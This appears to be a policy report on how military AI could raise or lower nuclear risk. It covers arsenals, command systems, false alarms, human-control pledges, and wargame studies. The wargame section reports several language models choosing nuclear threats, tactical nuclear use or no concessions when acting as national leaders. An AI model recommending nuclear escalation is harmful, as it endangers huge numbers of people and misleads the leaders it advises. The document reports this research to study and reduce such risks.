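# Reducing nuclear risks from military AI: regional and transregional policy options

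## Which states and which uses of AI are at issue?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed human perception or judgement, such as finding a missile launcher in a satellite image or proposing a course of action to a commander. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Their use of military AI may change how fast a nuclear crisis unfolds, how well leaders understand it and how safe each side believes its own weapons to be. Governments and researchers have proposed measures to reduce the danger, some involving only two neighbouring rivals and others involving nuclear-armed states from several parts of the world.

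### The nine states and their rivals

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of the nine nuclear-armed states as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Diplomats call them the P5. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Many public estimates of nuclear arsenals come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent research body. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in its latest yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use. The rest were retired but not yet dismantled.

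| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads | Main nuclear rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Russia, China, North Korea |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | United States, United Kingdom, France |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | United States, India |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | Russia |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | Russia |
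| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | Pakistan, China |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | India |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | None with nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | United States |

The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 kept on high alert on ballistic missiles. Their rivalry also involves France and the United Kingdom, which are NATO allies of the United States. China has the fastest-growing arsenal. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes India as increasingly seeking missiles that can reach all of China, while continuing to plan for war with Pakistan. North Korea confronts the United States and its ally South Korea. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

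These estimates are becoming harder to make. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the two sides no longer declare the official data it required. The British government stopped disclosing the size of its arsenal in 2021. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would do the same, and that he had ordered more warheads.

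### Command, deterrence and escalation

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to warn of attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. According to US Defense Department assessments reported by Kristensen and Korda, infrared satellites in China's emerging system can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then probably corroborate the warning, which would let the leadership fire back before the first warhead lands, a posture known as launch on warning. China has not declared this posture, and in November 2025 it reaffirmed its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

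The pressure to decide quickly comes from the logic of deterrence. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos help preserve this capability. Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems to reduce or prevent retaliation.

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) defines strategic stability narrowly, as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait out an ambiguous alarm. Even a mistaken belief that an opponent can find them can give it reason to build more weapons, raise their alert status or automate part of the launch process. Boulanin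 and colleagues point out that a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, could unsettle a state before the rival has deployed anything.

In a paper on military AI and escalation, SIPRI (2025) calls escalation to nuclear use deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government facing defeat in a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to stop the fighting. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that its action will cross the opponent's threshold. A conventional strike that happens to damage the opponent's nuclear deterrent could cross that threshold. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised actions, including a response to a malfunctioning warning system.

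### AI inside and outside nuclear forces

Some uses of AI are within nuclear forces themselves. In early warning and surveillance, AI can classify what sensors detect, search large volumes of intelligence for patterns and estimate whether an opponent is preparing an attack. In command systems, Boulanin and colleagues expected more modest gains, such as better force planning, protection against cyberattack and long-endurance drones that could carry messages if satellites failed. AI can also help steer weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres, will reportedly operate autonomously, largely because operators cannot control a vehicle remotely at such distances and depths.

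Other uses belong to conventional forces but can still affect nuclear ones. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, give the example of AI that guides long-range conventional missiles and improves the tracking of mobile nuclear launchers. Together, these two capabilities would make an opponent's deterrent easier to destroy without using nuclear weapons. Uncrewed vessels that can search for submarines for months at a time raise a similar worry, as do AI-assisted cyber operations against satellites.

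Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. SIPRI gives the example of a state using AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear operations. The attacker may be seeking an advantage in a conventional battle, while the victim sees an attempt to disable its nuclear deterrent. A rule that covered only the decision to launch nuclear weapons would not apply to most of these systems.

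Decision-support systems, which gather information, assess it or recommend action to a human commander, can be used within NC3 or outside it. A system that advises on the movement of conventional forces can influence a nuclear crisis even if it has no connection to NC3.

### Older automation and newer AI

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) defines AI as computational techniques that let machines solve complex problems that previously required human cognition. Under this broad definition, nuclear forces have used something like AI for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union saw a role for automation in warning, targeting and transmitting orders as early as the 1960s.

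The older systems followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. The best-known case is Perimetr, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1985 and which Western writers call the Dead Hand. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the system first checked whether someone had switched it on, then whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and then whether a communications link to the General Staff still worked. It did nothing if the link worked, and otherwise passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Anyone who knew a system's rules could predict its output, provided that the hardware worked. The hardware sometimes failed, as in June 1980, when a single faulty computer chip caused US warning systems to report a Soviet attack.

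Machine learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, replaces much of a program's hand-written logic with statistical relationships that the program extracts from large amounts of training data and applies to new cases. This makes it useful for analysing images, radar signals and other material for which nobody can write complete rules. However, even a program's designers may struggle to explain how it reached a result or to predict how it will handle inputs unlike its training data. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which imperceptible changes to an image made a recognition system mislabel what it showed.

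Large language models are machine-learning programs trained on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise intelligence, answer questions or draft plans. They came into wide use after Boulanin and colleagues had published their study, so its forecasts should be treated with some caution. In 2020 the team thought machine learning unlikely to transform nuclear command in the near term, because command systems were already heavily automated and the new algorithms were too unpredictable for them. Most specialists agreed that machine learning should stay out of nuclear command and control, but in 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had called for an automated American system based on it.

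### What is known about adoption

"Nuclear-armed states have not been transparent" about AI in their nuclear forces, Boulanin said in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for the 2020 study. They have become only a little more open since. Kristensen and Korda say it is clear that AI and machine learning now contribute to the development and operation of many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They assume that AI is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, training staff on simulators and routine monitoring of the forces, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. No government has published enough for an outsider to confirm this.

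*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) is the fullest recent survey, drawing on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. Saalman found by far the most official material in the United States, where AI may already support diagnostics in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), maintenance and planning for the B-52H bomber, and management of the warhead stockpile. The US national laboratories also use OpenAI models.

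China was a distant second in official openness. Saalman nonetheless links AI to guidance in the DF-26 missile and in hypersonic glide vehicles, and to situational awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and the H-6N bomber. Indian officials mostly discuss drones, border security and conventional warfare. Technical and industry reports suggest that AI is used to manufacture India's nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, but this is far removed from using AI in a launch decision. Much of the survey calls for the same caution, because reports that an aircraft or missile contains AI seldom establish what the software does on a nuclear mission, or whether it has any part in one.

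For the remaining states the public evidence is thinner:

- **Russia:** Press reports describe upgrades to Perimetr, but Boulanin and colleagues could not determine whether these involve AI. Poseidon is the clearest sign of interest in autonomous delivery.
- **France and the United Kingdom:** Both have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Their 2025 agreement to coordinate nuclear forces came with a wider defence programme that includes joint work on AI, though this does not establish a nuclear application.
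- **Pakistan and North Korea:** The 2020 study surveyed both, and for North Korea it went as far as listing the universities that conduct AI research.
- **Israel:** Boulanin and colleagues left it out, because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

This secrecy adds to the problem because a government that cannot tell what its rival has automated must base its plans on a guess, and a cautious military planner will tend to overestimate how much that is.

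### Kinds of policy response

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. Typical examples are advance notice of a missile test and a hotline between two military headquarters. Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons, their deployment or their use, often with a means of checking compliance. New START combined the two by capping deployed strategic weapons and requiring the parties to exchange data about them.

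Either approach can be regional or transregional. A regional arrangement joins rival states in one region, such as India and Pakistan, while a transregional one joins nuclear-armed states from several regions, for instance through a joint P5 statement or a United Nations resolution. In March 2025 Su and colleagues found no governance framework devoted to AI and nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but most of the field still lacks governance.

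### Why regions differ

SIPRI focused on the regional question in a two-year project that ended in June 2020. Its researchers held workshops in Sweden on the Euro-Atlantic area, in China on East Asia and in Sri Lanka on South Asia, followed by a transregional meeting in New York. Specialists in AI, arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security took part. These meetings produced three volumes of essays titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the volume on the Euro-Atlantic area, Saalman (2019) the volume on East Asia and Petr Topychkanov the volume on South Asia.

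The project's main hypothesis was that military AI would affect stability differently across regions, depending on the size and sophistication of arsenals, the speed of adoption, geography, political tensions, technological symmetry, and the maturity of relations between rivals. Arsenal size matters because a small force can lose fewer weapons before it stops deterring. The United States has some 3,700 usable warheads and North Korea about 60, so better American tracking of mobile launchers could threaten a large part of the North Korean force, while the same improvement in North Korean tracking would threaten very little of the American force.

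A given technology's effect on stability can therefore depend on how evenly matched the two states are. Boulanin and colleagues reason that if the stronger side uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, it may further undermine the weaker side's deterrent. But if the weaker side manages to adopt AI, it may restore some mutual vulnerability, making a first strike less attractive to both. The speed of adoption also matters, because a state that falls behind may compensate by adding warheads or raising its alert level.

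India and Pakistan face nuclear risks even though their arsenals are similar in size. They share a border, and short missile flight times leave little time to check a warning. Proximity can also restrain them, since radioactive fallout may drift back over the attacker's own territory. In their brief conflict of May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, but the attacks illustrate how close conventional operations in South Asia can come to nuclear forces.

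Washington and Moscow are much further apart and have decades of treaties and crisis communication behind them, though both have weakened. Other pairs have far less to build on, and SIPRI notes that some nuclear-armed states lack strategic dialogue or direct communication altogether. According to the 2020 study, it is hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much.

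The comparison rests on expert discussion and open sources, cannot measure the effect of any one factor, and includes no volume on the Middle East. It does explain why a measure designed for two large, distant arsenals may work poorly for two small, neighbouring ones. The regions also influence one another. China arms with the United States in mind, India watches China, and Pakistan watches India, so an American advance in AI-assisted targeting could change Pakistani plans. An agreement between India and Pakistan alone would not address the source of that change.

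## How could military AI raise the risk of nuclear war?

In most accounts of how AI could lead to nuclear war, a person still makes the final decision. The risk comes from what that person is told beforehand, such as a false alarm, a recommendation that nobody can check, or a report that the country's submarines are no longer safe. Several more things then have to go wrong before anyone uses a nuclear weapon, and a well-chosen measure can prevent one of them. The evidence for these pathways is uneven. False alarms have been documented for decades, but nuclear war set off by AI has occurred only in simulations and fiction.

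### False and manipulated warnings

A warning system that uses machine learning can mistake something harmless for a missile, and an opponent or third party can deliberately cause this mistake. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* lists fabricating a nuclear threat among the ways AI could unsettle deterrence. Less advanced methods have already had a similar effect. Cyber operations triggered false missile alarms during the war in Ukraine, according to Wan's *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026). Fabricated news could also mislead leaders. In May 2025, mainstream media in India and Pakistan carried AI-generated reports of battlefield successes.

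Human supervision does not always catch such errors. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) cites the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop.

A false warning leads to nuclear use only if it passes every check, reaches the leadership and convinces them, and they are prepared to fire before the supposed missiles land. A second, independent sensor, a direct line to the supposed attacker, or advance notice of missile tests can stop this sequence early. Sethi also recommends an air gap (no electronic connection) between early-warning systems and launch commands, so that a corrupted warning cannot become a launch order without human action.

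### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system can produce alarms that are nearly always false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10 million, that the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 10 billion days, the system would detect 999 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. When an alarm sounded, the chance of a real attack would therefore be about 1 per cent.

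Bayes' rule gives the same result. If p is the chance of attack before the alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). In a crisis, p may be much higher. If it rises to 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the same machine has about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
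|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 per cent |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 91 per cent |
| Crisis, with a less reliable system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 9 per cent |
| Crisis, with a second system showing no attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 for each system | About 1 per cent |

The last row assumes that the second system is equally accurate and fails independently of the first. If both rely on the same software or the same corrupted data, the second adds much less.

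No government can fill in the table with real values. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), speaker Alon Orlitsky argued that mathematics cannot provide the probability of a nuclear incident in the coming year. An officer who faces an alarm has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm and how far to trust the machine.

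In September 1983, at a tense point in the Cold War, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported an incoming American missile and later four more. He had to judge whether the attack was real. Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested, and he decided the warning was probably false. According to the AI Incident Database, he had no direct means of confirming this, because Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Accounts differ on whether he notified his superiors. A rare alignment of sunlight, high-altitude clouds and the satellite had caused the false alarm. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

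Petrov in effect assumed that the system had a high false-alarm rate, as in the third row of the table, which makes an alarm weak evidence even in a crisis. An operator might not have the same doubts about a modern system with years of good results, and might have no way to see which features of the image had produced the alarm. Much also depended on one officer, since a colleague who followed the protocol would have passed the warning up the chain of command.

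### Less time to decide

AI can help militaries detect threats, choose targets and coordinate forces faster. If both sides in a conventional war use it this way, each has less time to work out what the other is doing. Faster fighting leads to nuclear use only if it also pushes political leaders to decide faster. They might disperse missiles or authorise a strike before they have checked their information. For this to lead to nuclear use, the opponent would also have to interpret the move as preparation for a nuclear attack and act on that interpretation.

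The danger is greatest where missiles are ready to fire. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep forces they can launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning posture. China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers, although China's new warning satellites could reduce the margin this provides. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, whereas China may require a collective decision.

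Lowering alert levels would give leaders more time, and so would requiring several people to approve each critical step. A crisis hotline helps if someone can answer it quickly and with authority. None of these measures requires an agreement about the AI itself, so they are easier to negotiate than limits on software.

### Advice that nobody can check

SIPRI points out that a decision-support system can influence a decision without recommending anything, because its layout and wording affect what a commander notices. Forecasts also vary in quality, because physical laws determine where a ballistic missile will land, but no such laws predict whether an opposing leader is bluffing. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on judgements about an opponent's intentions.

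A military AI system could wrongly conclude that an opponent is preparing to attack. This error becomes dangerous if staff report the conclusion to leaders without saying how uncertain it is, and if the leaders have no other assessment to compare it with. Automation bias makes both more likely. The leaders could then take a step that alarms the opponent, such as raising nuclear alert levels. Governments can interrupt this sequence by testing systems, training users to question their outputs and requiring a separate analysis from different sources. They could also exchange training and testing standards with other countries without revealing the systems themselves.

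### War games with language models

Since 2024 several teams have tested what language models choose when they act as national leaders or advise them. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could take 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. No model showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the game, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. The rate was 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a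 version without the usual safety training.

Rivera and colleagues called their experiment an illustrative proof of concept. It had no human players, although SIPRI later cited it as showing that models escalated more than human participants.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The experts, 214 people in 48 teams, played a wargame, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often used a new AI weapon for targeting. The simulated discussions contained little real disagreement, and describing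 the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths barely changed the results.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most violent results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at once, first declaring an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, appeared in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Actions reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the game's accident rule raised it to the maximum.

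GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of these may explain part of the difference. The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game.

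The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It used 151 multiple-choice scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied the wording and the state being advised. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent. The results differ from Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas a game with a dozen or more turns offers many chances to cross the nuclear threshold at least once.

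The findings on consistency may be more useful to a defence ministry. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent its answers varied between nuclear and non-nuclear options. The average rate of nuclear threats and use also depended on the state being advised. It was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrines.

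Other experiments confirm how much depends on the set-up:

- **Language:** Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a one-turn game in which a nuclear strike always won and nobody could retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.
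- **Instructions and settings:** Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, and an instruction to consider de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent.
- **Scenario:** In a Taiwan Strait simulation described in NSI's *Artificial Instinct*, a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, the AI played defensively while the human players raised the stakes.

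Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can easily reduce escalation, but also that a careless or hostile user could probably increase it just as easily. The results come from a single small model, which is a narrow basis for policy.

These games are weak evidence of what a government would do. A real leader has advisers, allies, intelligence that the models lacked, and personal reasons to fear a nuclear war. The researchers tested general-purpose models, most of them without the documents, tools and instructions that a military would add. All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026. Only Lamparth and colleagues and the NSI team compared models with people. The experiments still give procurement officials a reason to test a system repeatedly, in several languages and with different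 wordings, before anyone uses it for advice in a crisis.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war if it works well enough to threaten an opponent's retaliatory forces. To disarm an opponent, a state would have to locate and track nearly all of the opponent's mobile launchers and submarines, then destroy them at almost the same time. An opponent that believes this is possible, even wrongly, may launch early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons first.

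If AI made mobile launchers easier to destroy, small forces would be at greater risk than large ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a small force is then about 12 per cent. If AI raises the chance per launcher to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82 per cent, while the chance of destroying all 200 launchers in a larger force is still only about 13 per cent.

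A state without nuclear weapons can damage another state's nuclear forces during a conventional war. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 drones that it had trained with AI. Wan cites an estimate that the attack disabled 10 to 13 bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 doctrine had already listed drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, though officials did not. Parked bombers are far easier to find than submarines, so the attack is weak evidence of whether Russia's deterrent as a whole would survive.

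States can respond by agreeing not to target one another's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or agreeing to keep search drones away from submarine patrol areas. Both promises are hard to verify. A state can also protect its own forces with decoys, dispersal and quieter submarines. This requires no trust in the opponent but may encourage an arms race.

### Incidents between autonomous machines

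An uncrewed vessel or aircraft may collide with another craft or fire by mistake. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describes a fictional "2030 Flash War" that starts when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. AI systems on both sides classify each new move as hostile and recommend a stronger response, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. However, Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Johnson does not explain how another nuclear-armed state enters the war or why its leaders decide to fire.

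In a more realistic sequence, the accident would have to kill people or destroy something valuable, the victim would have to think it was deliberate, and both governments would have to keep retaliating until a nuclear-armed state feared a major defeat. Lamparth and colleagues' game tested the early part of this sequence. In the game, an AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The human teams responded differently depending on whether China then seemed to seek escalation or to preserve the status quo. But earlier in the game, information about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on their choices.

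These results support measures that clarify intentions quickly. Two states could agree on how their uncrewed craft should behave near one another, how to report a malfunction and whom to call after a collision. This would work best between neighbours or navies that regularly meet at sea, and it could start with conventional forces.

### Intrusion into command systems

AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software and networks, and Sethi warns that it could break the encryption that protects nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An intruder might block an order, corrupt a warning or only copy data, and the state under attack may not be able to tell which of these has happened. If it fears it is about to lose control of its nuclear weapons, it may delegate launch authority to lower-level commanders or use the weapons while it still can.

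Conventional wars already involve attacks on shared networks. In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted the Viasat satellite network, probably to cut off the Ukrainian military's communications. Wan points out that states have no common standard for judging the severity of an attack on a satellite with both conventional and nuclear uses. Even ministries within one government may disagree. Sethi proposes a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and crisis communication channels. Such a ban would be difficult to police because espionage and preparation for sabotage can begin with the same intrusion, but each side would at least know how the other would regard such an intrusion. Backup links and isolated networks offer protection whether or not a rival complies with the ban.

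### Deployment before systems are ready

Competition can make all these failures more likely. A government that believes a rival is ahead may shorten its tests or give a system a more important role than the evidence supports. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report on US Defense Department trials of five language models for military planning. An Air Force colonel involved in the trials said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term".

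Early deployment of military AI could lead to nuclear war only if an untested weakness matters in a crisis, when data may differ sharply from anything seen in peacetime exercises, and commanders have come to depend on the system. A state can prevent this by setting its own testing standards and keeping the ability to switch back to older methods. Talks about testing could also reassure a rival that it need not rush, but a state may refuse to join them if it thinks they would expose its own delays.

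### How AI could reduce the risk

The same technologies could make a nuclear crisis safer. Better classification of satellite and radar data could reduce false alarms. A War on the Rocks article discusses an algorithm that could encourage restraint by giving leaders compelling evidence that an alert is false. It would add to existing checks such as "dual phenomenology", the American practice of seeking confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. In the illustrative crisis above, one reliable second opinion lowered the estimated probability that the attack was real from 91 per cent to 1 per cent.

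Proving that such an algorithm works would be hard. A program that labelled every nuclear alarm false would have been right every time so far, but it would miss a real attack. Developers would have to rely on simulated attacks, which may not resemble a real one.

AI could also give leaders more time by sorting information faster, provided they use the minutes saved to think and the military does not shorten its timetable. It can also make communications more reliable by detecting faults and cyber intrusions and keeping messages moving when part of a network fails. A government that is confident its orders will get through has less reason to launch early or to delegate authority in advance.

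Some of the fear that AI will expose submarines may be exaggerated. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so navies search mainly by sound, and software cannot recover a signal that no sensor has picked up. Submarines are also rare, so, as with missile warnings, even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. If ten of 100,000 patches of ocean contained a submarine, a detector that wrongly flagged one empty patch in 1,000 would report about 100 false contacts and at most ten real ones. A navy would have to investigate them all while the submarines kept moving. SIPRI, citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, expects key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to remain survivable in the near term. It is less confident about smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

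## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them. The wording of these seven commitments differs, and the differences matter most for the warnings and advice that reach a leader before any decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

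The usual terms for human control come from debates about conventional weapons, and nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions of their own. Under a 2012 US Defense Department definition, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can do both without approval, and can stop it. A fully automated weapon has nobody in either role. These definitions appear in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey of national positions last reviewed in July 2026.

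Terms such as "human in the loop" are hard to apply to nuclear command. A drone operator may approve one attack at a time, whereas a president approves a plan that other people prepared, based on warnings that others assessed. Officers then transmit and carry out the order. A government that promises a human in the loop has to say which of these stages the promise covers. Even Perimetr, the Soviet system that could pass on launch authority after an attack, left the last step to someone in a bunker.

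According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, the Defense Department avoids the phrase for conventional weapons because it suggests that a person interacts with the weapon continuously from launch to impact. The department instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a lower standard than it applies to nuclear weapons. Saalman warns that having two standards could complicate rules for equipment used for both, such as a bomber that can carry either kind of weapon.

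### The broad wording of the three Western powers

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official US advisory body, recommended that the main powers affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, suggested a similar statement that year. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, he recalls that Defense Department staff found the proposal strange and wondered why anyone would give that decision to AI.

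Britain made the earliest declaration in the Arms Control Association's survey. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, the government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" suggests that authority stays with elected leaders, but the pledge still allows the armed forces to use AI in those systems.

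France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) went further a few weeks later in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies to any kind of automation. The three governments also said they would maintain procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options.

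In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use. Including decisions to end nuclear use matters because a promise that covered only starting it would leave open whether software could keep a nuclear exchange going.

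In its report to the NPT conference in May 2026, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", dropping the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The change could widen the promise, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or weaken it, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association reads the sentence as reaffirming existing policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

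The U.S. Congress used narrower language in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act. It declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and mentioned the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It did not mention the information on which a president decides. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early-warning networks.

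The United States also tried to win wider support for the broad wording through a 2023 political declaration on military AI. According to SIPRI, the wording was removed from the updated version because officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned it, fearing that stressing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

### What the other states have said

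**India** has promised human control only over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the text posted by its UN mission, India (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026), reported a broader promise that decisions "regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, and the Arms Control Association quotes similar words. Such decisions could include raising alert levels, moving launchers or choosing targets. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri may have departed from the prepared speech, but the posted text supports only the narrower promise. In India's command structure, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies information for its decision. India could use AI for much of the executive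 council's work without breaking the narrower promise.

**Pakistan** has endorsed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons without quite promising to follow it. In a submission to the United Nations, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supported this principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it, but in NPT usage that term excludes Pakistan. Pakistan came closer to a commitment of its own when it endorsed the 2024 REAIM blueprint, a non-binding summit text on military AI that repeats the broad Western wording.

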